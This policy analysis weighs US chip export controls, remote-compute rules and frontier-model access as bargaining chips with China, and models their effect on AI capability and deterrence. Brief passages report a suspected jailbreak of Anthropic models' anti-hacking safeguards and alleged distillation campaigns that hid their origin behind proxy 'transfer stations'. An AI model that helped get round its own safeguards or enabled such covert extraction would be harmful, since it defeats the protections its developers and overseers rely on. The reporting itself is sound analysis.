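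A state can reinstate a suspended rule, but buyers keep what they bought during the suspension, so how reversible the concession is depends on the goods. The rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, for instance, will return in January unless BIS extends the suspension again. A batch of software updates bought during the truce is a minor gain, but a subsidiary that buys manufacturing machines will still have them after the rule returns. Every extension of the truce gives it more time to buy them.

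### Memory and chipmaking equipment

High-bandwidth memory is a component, so its value depends on what the buyer can already make. A Chinese company with plenty of processors but too little memory could finish many more AI chips if it could import more memory, while a company short of processors would gain almost nothing. Allowing memory exports could therefore add more computing power per dollar than selling finished chips, but the seller would find it harder to predict the size of the gain. Once a factory has packaged the memory with a processor, no one can practically recover it.

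The Bureau of Industry and Security began controlling exports of this memory in December 2024, in the same rule that added restrictions on chipmaking equipment. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs sees the control as a way to close potential loopholes in the restrictions on advanced chips. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the memory, so an American offer to relax the control would also depend on these two South Korean companies and, in practice, on their government.

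Equipment is the hardest concession to take back because the buyer can keep making chips with it after the seller has left. Suppose a chip works for five years and the supplier ends all cooperation one year after a deal. A buyer that rented 10,000 chips loses access to all of them. A buyer that bought 10,000 chips can use each for four more years, for a total of 40,000 chip-years of computing. A third buyer received a production line that takes a year to install and then makes 10,000 chips a year for ten years. The line has made no chips when cooperation ends, but the buyer can still use it to make 100,000 chips, which provide 500,000 chip-years. These figures are invented, but the ranking would be the same for any line that runs for more than a few years.

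The example assumes that the buyer can keep the line running alone, which is doubtful for the most advanced machines. They need spare parts, specialised materials and visits from the manufacturer's engineers. Some also need software, and the December 2024 rule clarified the controls on the keys that unlock it. A supplier that withholds this support can reduce a factory's output over months or years. The buyer can prepare by stockpiling parts, training its own engineers or finding another supplier, so the threat weakens with time. The threat also requires the Netherlands and Japan to take part, because their companies service much of the equipment. A US Senate proposal would compel allies to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

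Washington can withdraw some access from foreign-owned chip factories in China. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) reports that Samsung and SK Hynix used to receive chipmaking tools under a standing authorisation and now need annual licences. The machines already in their Chinese factories stay there, but new tools depend on a yearly American decision, which the companies cannot ignore for long if they must keep upgrading to stay competitive.

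Chipmaking equipment is harder to take back than chips, even when the supplier can stop servicing it, because a production line declines gradually and the chips it has made keep working. Only copied model weights are as hard to take back, and a model usually loses its value much sooner than a factory.

### Computing power rented over a network

Remote rental is the easiest way of supplying chips to reverse. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia sends its data and programs over a network while the chips stay in the data center. The company can start within days because somebody else has already bought the hardware and connected the electricity. If the operator closes the account, the computing stops within minutes.

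Cutting off access to rented chips works well against inference. A company that uses them to answer its customers' queries loses that service immediately, unless it has chips elsewhere. It works less well against training, because at the end of a training run the customer has a file of weights that it can copy to China. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer in a little over 13 minutes. If the operator then switches off every chip, the customer still has the model. The customer needs hardware to run it, but far less than it needed for training.

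A customer can keep a partly trained model even if the supplier interrupts the training run. Engineers save copies of an unfinished model at regular intervals in case a machine fails, and a customer that downloads the latest copy can continue training wherever it has enough chips. Rental is therefore only partly reversible, because the supplier can prevent the next model but cannot recover one the customer already has. A supplier that wanted to preserve its leverage would need to cut off access before a large run finished, so it would need to know that the run was under way.

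A state may also be unable to cut off access because someone else controls the chips. According to ABC News, Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In June 2025, Nvidia decided to stop selling to Megaspeed, according to a joint statement by the US Commerce and Justice departments. That decision could keep new chips from the company, but only the operator or a government with authority over the buildings could turn off the chips already in its data centres.

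For years, American rules did not treat such rentals as exports. The law firm Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS similarly reasoned that a company was not exporting software by letting foreigners use it on an American server, as long as they could not download the code. A Chinese company that could not legally import an advanced chip could therefore legally rent the same chip abroad. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, by 369 votes to 22 according to Introl, but BIS issued its interim final rule before the Senate acted on the bill.

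### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip now needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre supplying a "significant volume" of computing power to certain foreign companies. The rule places this condition on the hardware and does not redefine renting out computing power as an export. In US export law, knowing includes being aware of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by not asking how the chip will be used.

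"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so an operator would cross the threshold with the 758th chip. A White House estimate from January 2025, quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, equated 26.9 million TPP with roughly 1,700 advanced chips, or about 15,800 each, which supports the per-chip figure. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so an operator would cross the threshold with the 334th chip.

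The threshold is low for training. If 757 H200s ran 16-bit calculations at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, they would perform about 10^25 operations in a year and need more than ten years to reach 10^26, the size of training run at which the Biden administration's unenforced control on model weights was set to apply. But the same chips could answer a large number of queries, so the rule leaves more room for using models than for training the largest ones.

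An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing the chips among several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the total covers "linked data centres", meaning facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A Chinese customer could still rent 700 H200s from each of several unconnected operators. This would work well for inference, where any site can answer any query, but would be of limited use for training a single large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly.

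Whether the computing counts depends on where the customer is headquartered. The rule covers companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or in a group of countries under US arms embargoes, which includes China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. A Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance would count as Chinese wherever its staff or servers were. A start-up that moved its headquarters out of China would be harder to classify, so data centres and chip exporters must also investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

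Computing for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show a user, is exempt because officials judged that these systems did not pose the same threat to national security. The same chips can be switched to training a language model within a day, so an operator that relies on the exemption needs to know what its customers are running as well as how many chips they rent.

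The licensing obligation continues after the first sale. If a data centre bought its chips to serve European customers and later starts supplying Chinese customers above the threshold, the operator needs a licence. The chips remain under American jurisdiction even if they are built into a foreign-made server. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. That deadline falls more than five weeks after the trade truce is due to expire.

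An operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". This threatens companies that plan to buy the next generation of chips far more than those content with the chips they have. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier deployments contestable, so operators may challenge the demand. Washington can now press operators to end existing access, but it still relies on them to do so.

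The rule now requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the data centre has no Chinese customers, because officials consider the risk of diversion higher there. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt as long as the exporter files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Governments that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions or a worse standing in the American export-control system. Those threats matter because Malaysian police can enter a data centre in Malaysia, but American export officials need Malaysian permission.

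BIS will review applications for data centres with Chinese customers case by case, with no presumption of denial. Washington could therefore offer China remote access in a later deal by approving more licences, without repealing or suspending any rule, and could attach an end date to each licence. This would give Washington more control over remote access than it had when renting compute needed no American permission, though it still could not take back a model that had already been copied.

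### Access to frontier models

A state can trade access to a model in two forms. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let foreigners query the model, or it can hand over the weights. Access through the developer's servers is easy to withdraw, and the developer can record every query. Handing over the weights is permanent, because the recipient can copy them without limit and run the model in secret. The recipient can also remove the safeguards.

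American controls first focused on model weights. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The November 2026 rule formally removed this control, which the Trump administration had never enforced.

By then the government had restricted the use of models in a different way. On 2 June 2026 an executive order set up a voluntary 30-day review of new models' cyber capabilities before release. Ten days later BIS directed the American company Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It cited a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting round the safeguards against using the models for hacking. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call this the first use of US export controls against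 an AI model rather than the chips that train it. By early July the department had reversed its ban on Fable 5, but the administration had also extended restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

The June order cut off access to hosted models quickly but indiscriminately. Anthropic could not determine its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone, including Americans. The order also fits poorly with the bureau's older view that letting a foreigner use software on an American server is not an export. A government that wanted to offer one country revocable access to a model would need a more precise method, such as verified accounts for named organisations.

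Using the switch may also have made it less valuable. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that foreign customers learned from the episode not to depend on American AI, and point out that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, the next day. Z.ai cannot have trained a model overnight, so the order can at most have influenced the release date and the advertising. The wider argument is more persuasive, because a customer that has seen a model disappear without warning has a reason to keep a downloadable alternative, which makes the threat of a cutoff less effective.

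*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes the American system as de facto licensing, in which officials use export controls to decide which models go to the public, which go only to approved users and which stay off the market. MacCarthy reports that China is moving the same way by requiring its most capable models to be closed. Beijing has not approved any American model for use in China, and American companies officially exclude Chinese users, but many Chinese researchers reach the models through foreign proxies. A developer can read queries sent through a proxy without knowing who sent them. Chinese authorities long tolerated this proxy use, then told users to uninstall Anthropic's models over fears of American surveillance.

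An agreement on model access would therefore require Beijing to permit something it has been discouraging. MacCarthy, an academic, proposes that the two governments use their dialogue on AI to work towards common safety tests, which could eventually allow each country's models into the other's market. Neither government has publicly adopted the proposal. The announced results of the 2026 summits include plans for communication about AI but no offer of access to a frontier model. Trump reportedly wants cooperation on "super intelligence" in Shenzhen, which could include such an offer or only talks about safety. On the public record, Washington has restricted access to models on its own authority and has not yet bargained over it with China.

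## How much capability a chip sale transfers

The case against trading chips to China rests on the empirical claim that more American chips would make Chinese AI much stronger. Chinese companies have built strong models despite export controls, so the fact that AI runs on chips is not enough to establish that claim. The effect of a sale depends on its size relative to the computing power China already has, and on how much China can gain by other means, such as smuggling or better training methods.

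### How far behind Chinese models are

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of model capability. By that index, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, puts the gap at eight months and estimates that much tighter export controls could stretch it to 18 or 24. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it closed the loopholes in its controls and stopped distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). The essay, published in May 2026, described the existing lead as "at least several months".

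The seven-month lead is a measurement, but the longer leads are forecasts by McGuire and Anthropic, who both favor tighter controls. Neither shows how a given cut in chips would translate into months of lead. Both also have a stake in the answer. McGuire led policy on AI and China at Joe Biden's National Security Council, so he is defending an approach he helped to run, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories that tighter controls would hold back. Nvidia, which argues for looser rules, has a stake too because it sells the chips.

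The measured lag of open models behind closed ones varies with the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares open (downloadable) models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, with closed ones on 17 benchmarks. It puts the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Some developers have probably tuned their models to the public tests. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general index, while its *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for hacking skills. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, released by the Chinese start-up Moonshot in July 2026, beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks by Moonshot's own figures. These comparisons leave out any models that laboratories in either country have not released.

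### From a number of chips to a share of national compute

The gap in computing power is much wider than the gap in models. McGuire estimates that China will produce about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's output alone is 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The two estimates for 2026 roughly agree, because Nvidia supplies roughly two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, so 4 percent of its output is nearly 3 percent of what all American chip companies produce. Chinese companies use more computing power than Chinese factories produce, because they also import, smuggle and rent chips.

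The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates how much AI computing power the United States and China would each gain from chips produced in 2026. The institute, a Washington think tank that wants to preserve a large American lead in compute, published it just before Trump approved H200 sales to China. With no exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much as China. With unlimited H200 sales, it would gain 1.2 to 6.7 times as much (the body of the report gives the low end as 1.3). China's share of the two countries' new computing power would rise from 2–5 percent to 13–45 percent.

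That result assumes that Chinese buyers spend as much on H200s as they would have spent on newer chips, with up to $15 billion in state subsidies, and that the imports don't displace any Chinese production. It also assumes that China smuggles in some of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. In some scenarios, Nvidia makes fewer chips for American customers to supply China. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much China would buy, or how much American companies will use Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 lacks. The institute also modelled the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip that Trump declined to sell. In its cautious scenario, the United States kept a fourfold advantage, and in its most aggressive one, China came out 1.1 times ahead.

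The January 2026 rule caps sales to China at half the quantity American customers have received. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, that Nvidia may have sold about 2 million H200s in the United States. By that estimate, the rule would allow China about a million.

Each H200 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so a million perform about 2 × 10^21, or 2 zetta-operations per second. The Institute for Progress estimates that by the end of 2025 Nvidia's customers worldwide had installed 21.4 zetta-operations per second of Hopper and Blackwell chips, the generations that include the H200 and the B200. About 0.4 zetta-operations of that total came from 1.46 million H20s. National totals are harder to establish, so the table uses assumed figures of 1 zetta-operation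 for China, which allows for Huawei's chips and older imports, and 20 for American companies, including the chips that Google and Amazon design.

| Sale to China | Computing power added (zetta-operations per second) | China's new total | China's share of the two countries' compute | American total as a multiple of China's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0 | 5% | 20 |
| 1 million H20s | 0.3 | 1.3 | 6% | 15 |
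| 1 million H200s | 2.0 | 3.0 | 13% | 6.7 |
| 1 million B30As | 2.5 | 3.5 | 15% | 5.7 |
| 2 million H200s | 4.0 | 5.0 | 20% | 4.0 |

The American total will grow while the chips are being delivered. If it doubled to 40 during the delivery of a million H200s, China's share would end at 7 percent instead of 13, though China would still have tripled its own computing power.

Defenders of selling the H200 to China point to the chip's age. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, notes that the H200's design dates from 2022 and that Nvidia has since moved on to Blackwell. Nvidia advertises Blackwell as 30 times better than the H200 at inference, which would make the older chip a minor concession.

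The Institute for Progress breaks that figure down. A factor of 2 comes from comparing 4-bit with 8-bit arithmetic, 3.5 from a test that suits Blackwell's faster networking, and 2.5 from ignoring Blackwell's higher price. Dividing the figure by the product of these factors, about 18, leaves Blackwell only 1.7 times better per dollar. Blackwell is up to five times better on the work that suits it best. For training, a cluster of H200s as powerful as a Blackwell cluster costs about 50 percent more, and a government could subsidise the difference.

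A buyer can make up for older chips by buying more of them, though this costs more. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concludes that the important difference is between selling a few hundred thousand H200-class chips and several million. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) therefore proposes that the rules protect America's lead in total compute instead of trying to keep China one chip generation behind.

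### Smuggled, rented and Chinese-made chips

A sale adds less to China's capability if Chinese companies can already get computing power another way. TBPN Digest's *Institute for Progress researcher* (2025) relays an estimate that smugglers brought about 100,000 controlled chips into China in 2024. Smugglers leave few records, so the estimate is uncertain. If all the chips were as fast as an H200, they would add 0.2 zetta-operations, a tenth of what a million H200s would add. Individual smuggling cases can still be large. Anthropic cites a federal case in which prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

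Rented computing power is harder to count and may matter more. According to a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on controlled American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. The table's figure of 1 zetta-operation excludes these chips because they are outside China. If Chinese companies could draw on 3 zetta-operations including rented chips, a million H200s would add two-thirds to their computing power instead of tripling it. The November rule on remote access could shrink this rented supply from February 2027, when existing data centres will need licences. H200 sales might then only replace the computing power Chinese companies had lost abroad.

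Evidence is mixed on whether Chinese laboratories can train competitive models on Chinese-made chips. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu built GLM-5, a strong coding model, entirely on domestic chips. The Institute for Progress reports that DeepSeek, another leading Chinese laboratory, failed to complete a training run on Huawei chips. Nvidia's H200 has about 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip at the end of 2025, and Huawei does not plan to match it until late 2027. Zhipu's success shows that a laboratory can train a competitive model on Chinese chips, but there are too few for every laboratory to do so.

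ITIF argues that American bans on chip sales help Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor. The Institute for Progress replies that Chinese factories already cannot meet demand, and that Beijing reserves part of the market for them whatever Washington allows. The institute has the better argument over the next year or two, since factory capacity limits Chinese output more than a shortage of orders does. ITIF's concern matters more over a decade, because Chinese chipmakers can spend their earnings on better designs and larger factories.

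Chinese companies describe the shortage as serious. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* finds that some participants in the Chinese debate want to buy the best foreign chips because they fear falling further behind, though Beijing has so far held back most purchases. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying controlled American chips "huge, really huge". Executives who want permission to import chips have reason to stress their value, but they also know better than outsiders what their engineers lack.

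### Distillation

Distillation gives a lab some of the benefit of computing power that another company has paid for. The lab sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the answers include the stronger model's reasoning, the lab also avoids much of the trial and error used to teach that model to reason.

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu's international name) of extracting billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used proxies known as "transfer stations" to hide where the requests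 came from. The agencies say distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy and has significantly shortened their development times.

The reported volume isn't enough to tell how important the practice is. A few billion tokens would be a tiny part of the trillions that large models train on, but a modest number of good reasoning examples can improve a model a great deal late in training.

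Beijing rejects the accusation but does not deny that Chinese companies use distillation. The Commerce Ministry described it as a neutral method that developers around the world use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In July the ministry had said that many American companies distilled Chinese models (CNA, 2026, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*).

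Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials also defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States that month. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. The documents are good evidence that distillation is widespread, but they cannot show how far behind Chinese models would be without it.

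Distillation makes chip controls less effective but does not make chips unnecessary. A laboratory still needs computing power to train on the stronger model's answers and to run the finished model, and Anthropic argues that tighter limits on chips would also make distillation harder. Because distillation requires a stronger model to copy, it is better suited to following closely than to taking the lead. This may partly explain why Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones despite the much larger gap in computing power.

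### Better algorithms

Developers can also improve a model by training it more efficiently. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. A laboratory that needed 60,000 chips for a training run one year would need about 10,000 to train an equally good model the next, if it learned the techniques behind that improvement.

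In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent growth in the capabilities of the company's models (Kaplan 2026). Kaplan added that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had supposed. The earlier Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after the first stage of training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for successful answers.

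An H200 running 16-bit calculations at 40 percent of its theoretical speed performs about 3 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so about 32,500 of them could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in that time. The run would take nearly ten months with 10,000 chips, roughly the number that several Chinese internet companies have each received. The strongest Claude models may have used more than 10^26 operations, since Kaplan's figure covers only most of the year's releases. Still, a Chinese laboratory that knew Anthropic's methods could probably assemble enough chips for one run of 10^26 operations without a new sale.

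Finding new methods takes a lot of compute, because researchers have to test their ideas on chips and most ideas fail. According to the Carnegie Endowment, OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research rather than for training and running the models it released. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This puts Chinese laboratories at a large disadvantage. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute than MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

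The disclosure therefore weakens Anthropic's claim in May that most gains in capability had historically come from using more compute, since that claim fits poorly with Kaplan's account of recent years. Kaplan's account does not contradict the company's other claim in May, that more compute also leads to better algorithms because more chips allow more experiments. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, similarly argued in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that regulators should look beyond the size of single training runs but that compute remained an important foundation for AI research.

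Estimates of how strongly research depends on chips vary. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If a laboratory tripled its research compute and kept the same staff, its progress would speed up by a factor of 3^0.45, or about 1.6. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes a closer link between compute and progress: investment in compute drives algorithmic progress, and slower compute growth slows capability growth.

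*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) points to evidence against the stronger versions of this view. Anthropic's research roughly doubled in speed within a year despite a shortage of chips for experiments, largely because AI took over more of the work. Davidson thinks such a shortage could still slow progress later. He also notes, in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), that some techniques help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. A lab with few chips may read about such a technique, test it on a small model and wrongly conclude that it does not work.

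### Whether progress has slowed

The February 2026 Brookings commentary defends chip sales on different grounds. It accepts that a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks, were only a few years away and required the best chips. The first country to build it could gain a permanent advantage, so even a short delay would be valuable. But the commentary holds that progress from larger models and more computing power seems to have "hit a wall" and that leading models have become nearly interchangeable. On that view, controls cost American companies sales in the world's largest chip market and protect little.

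The commentary's premise that AI progress had plateaued has not held up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that progress on Epoch's own index accelerated by about 90 percent starting in April 2024, well before the commentary appeared.

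Models improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This leaves room to doubt that superintelligence is near, though models have clearly kept improving quickly.

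Supporters of chip sales could argue instead that progress is fast but comes from algorithms, so chips matter less. This fits Kaplan's account better than a plateau does, but it would justify loosening controls only if finding better algorithms took little computing power, and the leading laboratories' spending suggests otherwise. Brookings also argues that controls have not stopped companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba from building highly capable models. That argument does not depend on a plateau, and the seven-month average gap supports it.

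Fast progress also makes each month of lead more valuable. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a country seven months behind is almost two doublings behind, so its models can handle tasks only about a quarter as long.

### Training, running models and the range of uncertainty

Selling H200s to China would increase its capacity to train models more than its capacity to run them. A million H200s would add four to five times the arithmetic speed of the 1.46 million H20s that the Institute for Progress counts. They would add only about 80 percent of the H20s' memory bandwidth, which matters more for running models. Both increases would be proportionally smaller if China's other chips were counted.

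More inference chips let a company serve more customers or run more copies of a model at once, and they can also make a single model more capable. The UK's AI Security Institute tested models on a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, none of them completed it until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens per attempt. Raising that limit doesn't change the model's weights, so a country with more chips can get more out of the same model than a rival with fewer. Laboratories also increasingly use AI to do AI research, so inference chips can speed up development of the next model.

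The gain from extra training compute can be roughly expressed in months of algorithmic progress. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, tripling a laboratory's compute is equivalent to 12 × ln 3 / ln 6 months of progress, or a little over seven. The required compute may fall faster for a laboratory that is catching up. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* puts the rate at sixtyfold a year, although a critic there objects that a few unusually inefficient models drive the result. At that rate, tripling compute would be equivalent to about three months of progress.

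By the same formula, a country with a twentieth of its rival's compute should trail by about 20 months at the sixfold rate and nine months at the sixtyfold rate. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. Distillation and rented chips could explain the difference, and so could American companies using much of their compute to serve customers and do research. The 20-month figure is close to McGuire's forecast for tighter controls, but that may be a coincidence, since McGuire does not explain how he reached his forecast.

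The gain depends on Chinese companies' existing compute as much as on the rate. If they already have access to 3 zetta-operations, including chips they rent abroad, a million H200s would gain them about six weeks to three and a half months. If they have only 1 zetta-operation, a million would gain them three to seven months, and two million up to 11 months. These figures are based on all of a country's chips being available for training, and they exclude any lasting increase in the pace of research, which could make the effect larger over several years. By the same method, a sale of 100,000 H200s would gain them one to five weeks.

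## How AI capability bears on deterrence

A million H200s might bring Chinese AI forward by six weeks to seven months. How that would affect deterrence depends on what Washington is trying to deter. It wants to keep China from attacking Taiwan, using nuclear weapons or crippling American infrastructure with a cyberattack. Some strategists would also have it deter any rival from racing towards an AI system so powerful that no other state could resist its owner.

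A chip sale changes China's decision about whether to attack only if several things happen in turn. Chinese laboratories have to build better models with the chips, the armed forces or intelligence services have to use those models, and that use has to improve an attack's chances of success. China's leaders then have to notice the improvement and consider it large enough to change their decision.

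| Action to deter | How more AI capability could change the decision | What public evidence shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Taiwan | Better targeting, drones and planning raise the chance of success | Chinese units seek American chips and Chinese commercial models | Whether either has changed the odds of a war |
| Nuclear strike | AI finds hidden submarines and missile launchers, so the victim cannot retaliate | Theoretical arguments on both sides | Whether any future AI could do this |
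| Major cyberattack | Models find and exploit flaws faster, and attackers hide more easily | Models have become better at hacking, and Chinese cyber units buy AI hardware | Whether fear of retaliation will keep restraining states |
| Bid for decisive AI superiority | A fast-growing lead gives the rival a reason to strike first | Theoretical arguments and war games | Whether leaders believe such a lead is possible |

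### A worked example

Suppose a government values a successful attack at 100, expects to succeed with probability p, and expects losses of 45 whether or not it succeeds. Its expected result is 100p − 45, compared with 0 for staying at peace. At p = 0.40 the result is −5, so it does not attack. If imported chips improve its forces enough to raise p to 0.50, the result is +5 and deterrence fails. The argument for denial is that withholding the chips keeps p at 0.40.

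Now suppose the government also relies on foreign supplies, worth 10 to it, that a war would cut off. At p = 0.50 the expected result is 50 − 45 − 10 = −5, so the government is deterred again, which is the argument for keeping a rival dependent.

| Situation | Chance of success | Cost of war | Supply lost through war | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sale | 0.40 | 45 | 0 | −5 |
| Sale, no dependence | 0.50 | 45 | 0 | +5 |
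| Sale, with dependence | 0.50 | 45 | 10 | −5 |
| No sale, costlier war | 0.40 | 80 | 0 | −40 |
| Sale, costlier war | 0.50 | 80 | 0 | −30 |

A single chip sale may raise the buyer's chance of success and also give it more to lose, so critics and defenders of sales can both claim to protect deterrence. The two effects cancel in this example only because they were set equal. They also change at different speeds. Delivered chips keep working for years, while a buyer can reduce its dependence by stockpiling or building its own factories. If the supply is worth only 4 when the government decides whether to attack, the expected result is +1 and it attacks.

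A sale matters to deterrence only when the decision to attack is already close. When war costs 80, the sale improves the expected result by 10 but does not change the decision. Nor does it change the decision of a government that wants its goal badly enough. If success were worth 200, the expected result at p = 0.40 would be +35, and the government would attack even without the chips.

### American chips in the Chinese military

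Evidence that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, wants American chips comes mainly from its own procurement documents. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related documents from the past three years. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100s, which need an export licence, to research electromagnetic and infrared modelling with DeepSeek and Alibaba models. Another unit wanted a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui province sought a cyber range, a practice network for hackers, with an "intelligent attack" capability.

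The corporate-intelligence company WireScreen found more than 540 records from 2019 to 2025 that name a specific AI chip (*PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Of these, 177 name the A100, which Washington barred from China in October 2022, though some of those purchases may predate the ban. The 58 records naming the H100 are clearer evidence of purchases after the ban, because Nvidia brought out that chip just as the controls began. The largest contract, for a computing cluster costing about $55 million, went to a supplier of China's National University of Defense Technology.

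Other records involve much smaller amounts. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, reports in its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. Some buyers had obscured ties to the military or intelligence services. A request for bids does not prove that the buyer received the chips, and public documents omit secret purchases. McFaul and Bresnick say their evidence cannot show how widely the PLA uses American chips.

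Jensen Huang has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk. Many of the PLA's procurement documents do require domestic technology, as McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge. But in hundreds of others the PLA asks for American hardware, so at least some units accept the risk. Huang's other claim, that China does not need Nvidia chips to build its military, is harder to refute.

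Many weapons need little computing power. A drone can recognise a target with a small model on a chip it carries, and engineers can train such a model on a modest number of processors. At about $30,000 per chip, the price implied by C4ADS's figures, even the $55 million contract would buy no more than about 1,800 chips. Smugglers brought an estimated 100,000 into China in 2024, so a small part of the illegal supply could meet all the military demand in these records. Licensing a million H200s to civilian companies would change very little for these military uses.

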